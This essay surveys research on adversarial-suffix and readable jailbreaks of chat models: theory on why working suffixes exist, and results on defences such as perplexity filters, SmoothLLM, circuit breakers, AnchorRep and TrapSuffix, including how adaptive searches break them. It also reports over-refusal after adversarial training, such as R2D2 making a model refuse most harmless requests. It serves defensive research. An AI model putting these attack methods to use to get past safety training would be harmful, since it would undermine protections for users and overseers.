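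This makes existence plausible, but it is not a proof, because the success rate is an assumption. A program that answers "No" to every message has a success rate of exactly zero, however many strings there are. If strings succeeded independently of one another with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* of them fail would be

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

With pN = 10³⁰, that is effectively zero. But the strings all pass through the same parameters, so one property of the model could make them all fail.

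The count also includes readable strings, some of which give reasons. The kitchen assistant that won't suggest desserts before dinner should change its answer when told that dinner is over. Any system that responds to reasons has strings that turn a refusal into help, and if people can lie to it, some of those strings will be lies. A working string is therefore not in itself a fault. The argument about values depends on strings that give no reason. Nearly all random 20-token strings are nonsense, so excluding the readable ones hardly changes the count.

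Random guessing could never find strings as rare as one in 10⁶⁰, because a computer that had tested a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10²⁷. Successful attacks must therefore either have much more common targets or use information that guides the search, as GCG does. Random variants of the request itself succeed far more often than one time in 10⁶⁰. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), even the hardest requests need only between about 100 and 20,000 variants to succeed on small open models, depending on the benchmark.

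A guided search can also miss strings that exist. When Carlini and colleagues tested their attacks on problems they knew had solutions, even the better attack usually failed.

### How much a short string can control

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) develops the counting argument into a hypothesis about why models are vulnerable. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so a 20-token suffix lets an attacker control about 300 bits. Fort suggests that adversarial attacks succeed because this is far more than is needed to specify the output, which is a single bit when the model either refuses or complies. This explanation would apply regardless of what values, if any, the model has.

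Fort also found that, on a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker had to choose about 8 input tokens for each output token they wanted to fix. At that rate, a 20-token suffix could dictate only two or three tokens. GCG suffixes produce longer openings, probably because Fort's targets were random tokens, while an agreeing reply that repeats the request is much more predictable. An attacker who could instead directly change the activations of one input token could dictate about 24 output tokens on the same model, and more than 100 on some larger ones.

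Having more possible inputs than outputs doesn't guarantee that an attack exists, though. A lock with a million combinations has only two outcomes, open or shut, and just one combination opens it.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for strings of up to 10 real tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a particular token the most likely to come next. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the article, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were most likely before the string was added. When they drew targets evenly from the whole range of likelihood, the success rate on Falcon-7b, an open model, was 46%. The search may have missed strings that work, so the failures don't show that none exist.

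Adding a string of four or fewer chosen tokens made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, initial likelihood had little effect on how long the string had to be. If openings that agree to a request behave the same way, safety training could make them very unlikely without making them much harder for an attacker to produce. However, these experiments targeted single tokens and did not test refusals.

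Bhargava and colleagues also proved that some outputs are out of reach for short strings, at least in a single attention layer. Let *d* be the size of the part of the layer's original output that points away from the target, *k* the number of tokens the attacker controls, and γ a limit on how much each of those tokens can contribute. The target is unreachable if

d > kγ

If the existing text contributes 12 units in the wrong direction and each added token can cancel at most 2, no string of five tokens will be enough. Each extra token raises the total that can be cancelled, so this guarantee does not hold for longer strings. It also covers only one layer, while a chat model has dozens.

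### A mixture of good and bad behaviour

The best-known existence proof is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023). They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to a text *s*, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good components, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. A prompt then changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

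odds of the bad component after s = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

If the prompt is text that the bad component would be much more likely to produce, the weight shifts towards bad behaviour. Suppose that α is one in a million and that each token of the prompt supplies 0.7 nats of evidence for the bad component, which about doubles the odds. The weights then change as follows:

| Tokens in the prompt | Logarithm of the odds | Weight of the bad component |
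|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | −6.8 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 30 | 7.2 | 99.9% |

After about 20 tokens, the bad component has even odds, and after 10 more it has almost all the probability. Further training helps little, because making the bad component a thousand times rarer forces the attacker to add only 10 more tokens. The required length depends on the logarithm of α, the bad component's initial weight.

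Wolf and colleagues count in sentences and score behaviour from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They assume that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. They then prove that a prompt of

n = (1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε, where ε is as small as the attacker likes. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the attention result.) The quantity β is the evidence per sentence, measured as a KL divergence between the two components. From experiments on Llama models, they estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ln(1/α) = 30, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.4 sentences.

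To test the theory, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences the copy generated. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the length predicted from their estimates of α and β. The model's default system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The theory also predicts that sampling many answers and keeping the best-behaved one would not help much. With β = 10, an attacker would need less than one extra sentence if the defender kept the best of 1,000 answers.

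### What the mixture argument assumes

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture formula alone assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that the bad part keeps behaving badly and stays distinguishable from the good part as the text grows. No prompt can worsen a model that misbehaves at random in one sentence out of a million, regardless of the prompt. Such a model also has no persistently bad component. Its chance of producing *n* bad sentences in a row is 10⁻⁶ⁿ, and the component's weight could not exceed this for any *n*, so the weight would have to be zero. The theorem therefore applies only to models with a persistently bad component, not to every model that occasionally misbehaves.

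Pretraining makes badly behaved characters likely, since the training text includes many such people. But in that case the proof shows only that a prompt can replace the well-behaved character with another one. This is compatible with the view that values belong to a character and not to the whole model.

The theorem also requires the model to treat the prompt as evidence about which component is writing. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) offer some support for this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. In controlled experiments, they trained models to suppress a behaviour, then tried to bring it back by putting many examples of it in the prompt. They also tested existing chat models. A formula based on the same kind of reweighting accurately predicted when the suppressed behaviour would return.

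Both studies used prompts that resemble the behaviour they elicit, which adversarial suffixes generally do not. In principle, a nonsense string can have the same effect, because only the ratio of its probabilities under the bad and good components matters. A string with a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ under the bad component and 10⁻⁹⁰ under the good one is extremely unlikely under both, yet it multiplies the odds of the bad component by ten billion. But the theorem does not establish that such strings exist, since its proof constructs prompts by sampling from the bad component. The measurements inside models also suggest a different mechanism, in which the suffix draws attention away from the request at the chat-template tokens.

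In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as making a weapon, and a query, the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the query. Their examples of acceptable prompts include a question followed by random characters, so their set-up suits suffixes better than Wolf and colleagues' does. They prove a lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak, assuming that harmful answers keep some probability after safety training and that the attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a given amount. Jailbreaking experiments make the first assumption reasonable, but the second comes close to assuming an answer to the disputed question of how far a change of wording can move a model that has learned to refuse.

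### Whether every output has an input

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove an existence result that needs no assumption about good or bad components. A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. They show that this holds for the layers of GPT-style models, which have the form

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here *x* is the layer's input, *f* is the layer's main computation, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the input to a standard size before *f* is applied. This limits how much *f* can add to *x*.

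The idea of the proof is easiest to see when *x* is a single number. Suppose the layer can add or subtract at most 5, and we want an output of 100. An input of 90 gives at most 95, and an input of 110 gives at least 105. Because the function is continuous, some input between 90 and 110 must give exactly 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to lists of numbers. If every layer can produce every output, then a stack of layers can too.

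Training can't remove this property, because the proof works for any continuous *f*. The proof depends on the normalisation and on adding the output of *f* back to the input. Without these, attention or a simple feedforward network can fail to be surjective.

Jiang and Haghtalab state that the theorem does not directly apply to prompt-based attacks such as GCG. In the theorem, the attacker can choose any list of numbers as the input at each position, whereas someone typing a suffix can use only the 32,000 that correspond to real tokens. Embedding suffixes were more successful than token suffixes in the experiments on poems and lists, which suggests that this difference matters in practice.

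Writing an answer one token at a time also breaks the guarantee. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that if a model feeds its first output vector back in as its next input, some pairs of outputs can never occur. In the one-number example, a first output of 100 becomes the second input, so the second output must lie between 95 and 105. The theorem therefore cannot simply be extended from one step to a whole answer. This does not show that harmful text is unreachable, since a real chat model feeds back a token and not the raw vector.

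The claim that every output is reachable is certainly false for short suffixes. If a model always picks its most likely token, each suffix leads to exactly one answer. There are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens but more than 10¹³⁵⁰ possible answers of 300 tokens, so these suffixes can produce only a tiny fraction of those answers. This limit gives developers little protection, because any of a huge number of harmful answers will satisfy an attacker.

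The result also concerns a model's ability to reproduce text more than its willingness to help. Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 output 20 sentences from newspaper articles published years after its training, along with 25 sequences of random words. The method worked every time, but it required already having the target text. They note that even the identity function, which returns its input, is surjective. Being able to reproduce a harmful text in this way is therefore not evidence about a model's values.

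They apply the theorem to suffixes by noting that an attacker needs to force only an agreeing opening, which contains no secrets. But no theorem about surjectivity guarantees that the model will then give the rest of the answer, and recovery training makes it less likely to do so.

### Length limits and defended systems

In practice attackers rarely have unlimited length, so it is more useful to ask how long a suffix has to be. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how the answer changes when developers train a model on suffix attacks. In their theory, the part of the error bound that depends on suffix length is governed by the ratio

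√M_test / M_train

where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length of the suffixes used in training. If an attacker makes the suffix four times longer, the developer needs training suffixes only twice as long to keep the ratio the same. On this account, extra length helps the developer more than the attacker.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer, a much simpler system than a chat model. This transformer lacks the usual nonlinear step in its attention and estimates a number from examples in its prompt. The "suffix" is a set of extra examples that the attacker can alter by a limited amount. Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that GCG's success rate rose with the ratio on all five. The pattern was much less consistent for attacks not used in training.

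A string that works on a model alone may also fail when the model is part of a system with added defences. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a guarantee for SmoothLLM, a defence that runs a model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt. The guarantee assumes that a suffix stops working once enough of its characters change, so it does not rule out suffixes that keep working after such changes.

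### What existence can reveal about values

None of these results proves that every chat model has a short working suffix made of real tokens. The counting argument makes it likely for most models, however, and searches have found such strings for many of them. Existence is then poor evidence about values, because an observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

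P(observation | no value against harm) / P(observation | value against harm)

If a working suffix almost certainly exists in both cases, the ratio is close to 1, so learning that one exists should hardly change anyone's mind.

This also affects the argument from suffixes to values. Its first premise was that a system with a value against serious harm will not help with it merely because someone adds a string that gives no reason to. If the premise covers every possible string, perhaps no complex system could satisfy it, including a person. A more reasonable version would require only that the strings that work are rare or hard to find. The argument's conclusion would then depend on measurements of how rare or hard to find they are.

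The amount of search needed to find a working suffix can still distinguish between models. Suppose that a search of fixed size breaks 80% of models that lack the value and 20% of those that have it. A success would then be evidence that a model lacks the value, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a failure would be equally strong evidence that it has the value. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a collection of models with known values from which to estimate real ones. But the amount of search needed can differ greatly between models that refuse the same ordinary requests, as it does between the original Llama-2 chat model and its fine-tuned copy.

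The length of the shortest working suffix is also informative, but it is an insensitive measure. In the mixture model, a thousandfold change in the weight of bad behaviour changed the required length by only 10 tokens, so a small difference in length could reflect a large difference in disposition. Searches also rarely establish which suffix is the shortest.

Transfer is the hardest of these observations to explain by the mere existence of adversarial strings. If one in 10⁶⁰ strings worked on each model, independently of whether it worked on the other, a suffix found on the first model would have a one in 10⁶⁰ chance of working on the second. Suffixes found on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 far more often than that, so the two models must share something that makes the same strings effective.

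## What defences and retraining reveal

The change a defence must make to stop adversarial suffixes from working is a clue to why they worked. Some defences screen or alter the input without changing the model, so their success is evidence about the suffixes but not about the model's values. Others retrain the model, which lets researchers check whether its response to readable attacks has also changed.

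### Filtering and scrambling the input

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose log perplexity, or average surprise per token, is above a threshold. Suppose ordinary text averages 3 nats per token and a suffix averages 9. A 15-token request with a 20-token suffix then averages

(15 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 35 ≈ 6.4 nats

and stands out clearly. If the prompt also contains 300 tokens of ordinary prose, the average falls to 3.4, and a filter that averages over the whole prompt would probably miss the suffix.

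SmoothLLM runs the model on randomly altered copies of a prompt and returns a response that agrees with the majority. If each of five copies independently has a 20% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the majority will be harmful only 6% of the time. If the chance per copy is 90%, the majority will be harmful 99% of the time. Voting therefore works well against strings that small changes usually break, but hardly helps against strings that usually survive those changes.

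In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested both defences on 100 harmful requests. They compared GCG suffixes with AutoDAN, a search that evolves readable prompts. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GCG | 28 | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AutoDAN | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | GCG | 7 | 3 | 1 |
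| Llama-3-8B | AutoDAN | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| Vicuna-13B | GCG | 71 | 9 | 2 |
| Vicuna-13B | AutoDAN | 49 | 49 | 46 |

The SmoothLLM results show that GCG suffixes are brittle, as one would expect if they exploit precise details of how a model processes odd text. AutoDAN's prompts mostly survived the same defence on Qwen and Vicuna but were brittle on Llama-3, so brittleness also depends on how hard the target is to break.

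The perplexity filter blocks strange strings, so it had no effect on AutoDAN, whose prompts look like ordinary text. We expected this from the surface-mapping reading.

WildGuard, a separate classifier trained to detect harmful requests, did better, cutting the average success rate of five attacks from 53% to under 1% by checking only the prompt. A different model could still recognise the requests as harmful, but the attackers had not optimised their prompts to evade WildGuard.

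### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers look for inputs that make it misbehave and train it to refuse them. In symbols, they choose the parameters θ that minimise

E over x of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ) ]

Here *x* is a harmful request, δ is the change the attacker makes to it, and the loss is high when the model gives a harmful answer. The inner step finds the change that raises the loss most for each request, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. The change can be a suffix or a shift in the request's embeddings. Shifts take much less computation to find because embeddings vary continuously.

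R2D2, from the researchers who built the HarmBench benchmark, trains a model against GCG suffixes and keeps updating them as the model changes. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate on Zephyr-7B, an open model with little safety training, from 85% to zero. But the model also went from answering 98.8% of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests to answering 33.6%. R2D2 evidently made the model refuse far more requests near dangerous topics, whether or not they were harmful. If it had instead strengthened a value against harm, the model would have had no reason to refuse harmless questions.

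### Changing how a model represents harm

A group that included Andy Zou, who also led the GCG paper, introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The method trains a model so that its activations leave their usual path when it processes harmful content, which disrupts the answer even after it has begun. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) found that GCG succeeded on 3% of requests to a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, compared with 39% for the original.

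Studies disagree about whether circuit breakers make a model less helpful. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained Llama-3 with the published circuit-breaker recipe and found that 77% of its responses to harmless but dangerous-sounding requests were gibberish. Its refusals of those requests fell by 49 percentage points, so gibberish had often replaced a refusal. Its score on an ordinary conversation test barely changed. Hu and colleagues saw no loss of helpfulness on XSTest, but they point out that the developers of circuit breakers had included XSTest in their training data.

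Wertheizer and colleagues designed AnchorRep to stop suffixes from transferring between models. They suspected that suffixes transfer because models organise harmful requests in similar ways. To measure this, they gave two models the same prompts and tabulated how similar each model's activations were for every pair of prompts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables, K and K′, after centring them:

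CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ²)

CKA equals 1 when two models relate the prompts to one another in the same way, and 0 when the relations in one model have nothing in common with those in the other. Within model families, suffixes transferred better between models with higher CKA, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so this similarity can't explain transfer in general.

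AnchorRep's training uses 30 harmful prompts and no attacks. It makes the model's activations on harmful prompts less like those of another model, moves them towards refusal, and penalises changes on harmless text. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of GCG suffixes, mostly transferred from other models, fell from 36% to 1.1%, while needless refusals rose by only 4 points on the main test. The other four models had rates below 3% before the training, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works.

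One control experiment casts doubt on the explanation. When the researchers removed only the CKA term, no suffix succeeded on Mistral, but needless refusals rose by 32 points. The other terms were therefore enough to stop the suffixes, and the CKA term mainly kept the model from refusing too much. This fits the measurements of suffix push better than it fits a theory of shared geometry, since a stronger refusal signal is harder for a suffix to overcome.

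After this training, models often responded to attacks with fluent text that was useless to the attacker, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading machine. Wertheizer and colleagues call this hollow compliance. When they retrained Llama-3 with differently worded examples of refusal, it usually refused outright instead. This suggests that hollow compliance came from the wording of the training examples, which is a simpler explanation than a model caring about harm and leaving out the dangerous part.

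### Suffixes are not tied to a topic

Wertheizer and colleagues also took 15 suffixes, each made for a single request, and tried them on 29 other requests to the undefended Mistral-7B. The table shows the success rates in per cent for four of the topics.

| Suffix made for | Chemical or biological | Cybercrime | Illegal acts | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 48 | 38 | 54 | 67 |
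| Cybercrime | 33 | 48 | 79 | 100 |
| Illegal acts | 43 | 39 | 78 | 100 |
| Misinformation | 21 | 29 | 56 | 100 |

Suffixes made for cybercrime worked on 48% of cybercrime requests, 79% of requests about illegal acts and 100% of those about misinformation. Success rates vary much more with the topic of the new request than with the topic the suffix was made for, so success depends mainly on how easily Mistral can be made to comply with requests on the new topic.

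Suffixes with a high loss, for which the search had apparently failed, worked on 71% of other requests, while those with a low loss worked on 46%. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that longer searches overfit. It also suggests that Mistral's refusals are easy to disturb. Appending random strings to the same requests would be a useful control, because Mistral might answer many of them with almost anything attached.

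On Llama-3 and Vicuna, suffixes made for one request worked on other requests in fewer than 1% of attempts. This shows only that such suffixes rarely generalise on those models. Wertheizer and colleagues' conclusion that universality results from insufficient safety training is too strong, since the 2023 search over 25 requests at once found suffixes that worked on most new requests to Vicuna and Llama-2.

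### When old suffixes stop working

TrapSuffix, which a later version of the paper calls Snare, interferes with the attacker's search. Du and colleagues choose a set of "trap" tokens that are rare in ordinary text. They then train the model so that a suffix containing one looks more promising to a search than a suffix without one, even though the model's answer stays harmless. One part of the training objective is

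max(0, L_trap − L_other + γ)

where L_trap and L_other are the attacker's losses for the two suffixes and γ is a margin, set to 0.42. If L_trap is 3.0 and L_other is 3.2, the penalty is 0.22. It disappears only when the trap suffix has the lower loss by at least the margin. Should an attack succeed anyway, the trap tokens in its suffix can reveal that someone searched for it on this model.

Du and colleagues report that the average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%, but they count a jailbreak as a failure if its suffix contains a trap token. Roughly 1,500 attempts produced 124 jailbreaks, or about 8%, and 109 of these had suffixes containing trap tokens. In one of the five attacks, every successful suffix contained a trap token, so the table gives that attack's success rate as zero, although about 30% of its attempts produced a harmful answer.

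Scores on two of three general tests fell by 0.7 to 4.2 points, apart from one slight gain. The third test gave erratic results. For example, Vicuna scored well below chance before retraining.

Suffixes optimised on the chat model before TrapSuffix training worked well on that model but never on the version produced by the training. The training freezes the original parameters and adds a small correction of about 16 megabytes. If such a small change disables a suffix, the suffix must depend on fine details of the model, which favours the input-quirk reading.

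TrapSuffix probably disabled the suffixes because its training targeted them, since even extensive retraining can leave suffixes effective. Starling, an open chat model, was made by training OpenChat-3.5 further. In tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, suffixes from Starling worked on 73% of requests to OpenChat, and suffixes from OpenChat worked on 78% of requests to Starling. On average, suffixes did no better on the model they came from. A good control would be an adapter of the same size trained only on harmless text.

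Du and colleagues also report near-zero transfer from the adapted model to the base model, but those results varied, and some suffixes kept limited effectiveness.

### Whether robustness carries over

If suffixes and readable jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, training against one should also protect against the other. If suffixes exploit a separate quirk, the protection should stay mostly on one side. *MixAT* provides data on both directions, from 40 harmful requests. It covers three kinds of readable attack. In PAIR and TAP, another language model rewrites the request until it works, and persuasion attacks wrap the request in an argument for answering it. These are the percentages for Zephyr-7B:

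| Further training on | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Persuasion | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 97.5 | 85 | 87.5 | 98.8 |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0 | 7.5 | 15 | 65 | 33.6 |
| Shifted embeddings | 5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 40 | 50.8 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 55 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 94.0 |

Training on suffixes protected Zephyr against PAIR and TAP, but much less against persuasion. This broader protection is hard to interpret because the model had also begun to refuse two-thirds of harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything resists most attacks, whatever weakness they exploit.

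Training on persuasive rewordings is a cleaner test, since the model still answered 94% of the harmless requests. It reduced GCG's success rate on Zephyr from 85% to 55%. It gave essentially no protection against GCG on three other models, where the success rate went from 47.5% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B, from 70% to 67.5% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 70% to 80% on a 32-billion-parameter one. With 40 requests, 2.5 points is a single request, so the small differences are not meaningful.

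Zephyr may be the exception because it had so little safety training to begin with. It answered 85% of plain harmful requests before it was trained on the persuasive rewordings and only 17.5% afterwards, so the training also taught it basic refusal. The other three models already refused at least three-quarters of plain harmful requests, and the training did not help them against suffixes.

The reverse test on Llama-3 gave a similar result. Training on shifted embeddings cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%. But TAP's rate did not change and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%, even though the model now answered only about half of the harmless requests.

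Hu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3 with a different readable attack, called inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes prompts that could plausibly have led to it. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3 on shifted embeddings, another on inpainted prompts and a third on both. They also tested an attack that keeps trying random variants of a request. The table shows the percentage of 100 requests on which each attack succeeded.

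| Further training on | GCG | Random variants | PAIR | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 99 | 30 | 98 |
| Shifted embeddings | 4 | 0 | 13 | 88 |
| Inpainted prompts | 20 | 88 | 13 | 23 |
| Both | 8 | 0 | 8 | 32 |

Each kind of training worked best against attacks like those it used, so the model's sensitivity to odd text seems partly separate from the gaps in what it refuses in natural language. Neuropsychologists similarly infer that speaking and understanding depend on partly separate systems when one patient can speak but not understand and another can understand but not speak.

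There was some overlap, since training on inpainted prompts halved GCG's success rate. Part of that drop may have come from greater caution, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests, down from 66% to 54% on this study's measure. The PAIR results also conflict with those from *MixAT*, where training on shifted embeddings gave no protection on the same model. The two studies used different requests, judges and training details, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

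AnchorRep suggests a shared component too. Its training included neither suffixes nor readable attacks, yet it weakened both when the attackers ran new searches directly on the trained models. Averaged over five models, GCG's success rate fell from 52% to 30%, AutoDAN's from 41% to 15% and PAIR's from 50% to 32%, though most of the improvement against PAIR came from Llama-3 alone. TAP fell only from 48% to 43%. (HARC, which strengthened the harm signal, can't help here because its tests left out GCG.)

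The limited carry-over favours the input-quirk reading of suffixes, because developers can remove much of a model's weakness to strange text without fixing its other weaknesses. Removing that weakness does not make the underlying refusals any deeper. After training on shifted embeddings, Llama-3 resisted GCG on 96 of 100 requests, but inpainted prompts, which contain little strange wording, still succeeded on 88. Readable attacks are therefore better evidence for the surface-mapping reading than suffixes, which support it less than their strangeness suggests.

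Broader training examples made those readable attacks much less successful. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of inpainted prompts per request from 1 to 16, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The rate was 61% after training on the 16 least effective prompts. These results fit the view that refusal mainly covers the kinds of wording that appear in training. However, the same method produced both the training prompts and the test attacks, so the improvement may be smaller against other kinds of readable attacks.

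### Fixed tests and new searches

Attackers who adapt their methods to a defence, including those who have an AI system run the search, have repeatedly broken defences that passed fixed tests. The attack success rate in a defence paper is therefore a minimum, because a better attack could succeed more often. For example, against Llama-3 with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on only 3% of requests, while random variants succeeded on 56% and inpainting on 92%.

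Tests that reuse existing suffixes are especially likely to overstate how well a defence works. AnchorRep cut the success rate of existing suffixes on Mistral to about 1%, but a new GCG search on the defended model succeeded on 40% of requests. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* also tested attention damping on existing suffixes, chosen so that 60% of the prompts worked before damping.

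Du and colleagues ran new searches against TrapSuffix. Even when the attacker knew all the trap tokens and avoided them, GCG failed on all 25 requests, and longer searches didn't help. But without the defence, GCG had succeeded on only 16% of such a set, or four requests, so there was little success to prevent. They also report that TrapSuffix stopped AutoDAN almost completely, but this is weak evidence that the defence carries over to readable attacks. AutoDAN stops searching when a reply contains no refusal phrase, and the training makes the model give harmless replies without such phrases. Nearly all of AutoDAN's apparent successes were harmless replies of this kind, and a search that judged the content of each reply would have continued.

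Attack success rates vary between studies even for the same undefended model. GCG succeeded on undefended Llama-3-8B 2% of the time in tests by Wertheizer and colleagues, 7% in those by Du and colleagues, 39% in those by Hu and colleagues and 47.5% in *MixAT*. A defended model with a 5% attack success rate in one study may therefore be no more robust than an undefended model in another. Comparisons are informative only within a single study that used the same attack, requests and judge.
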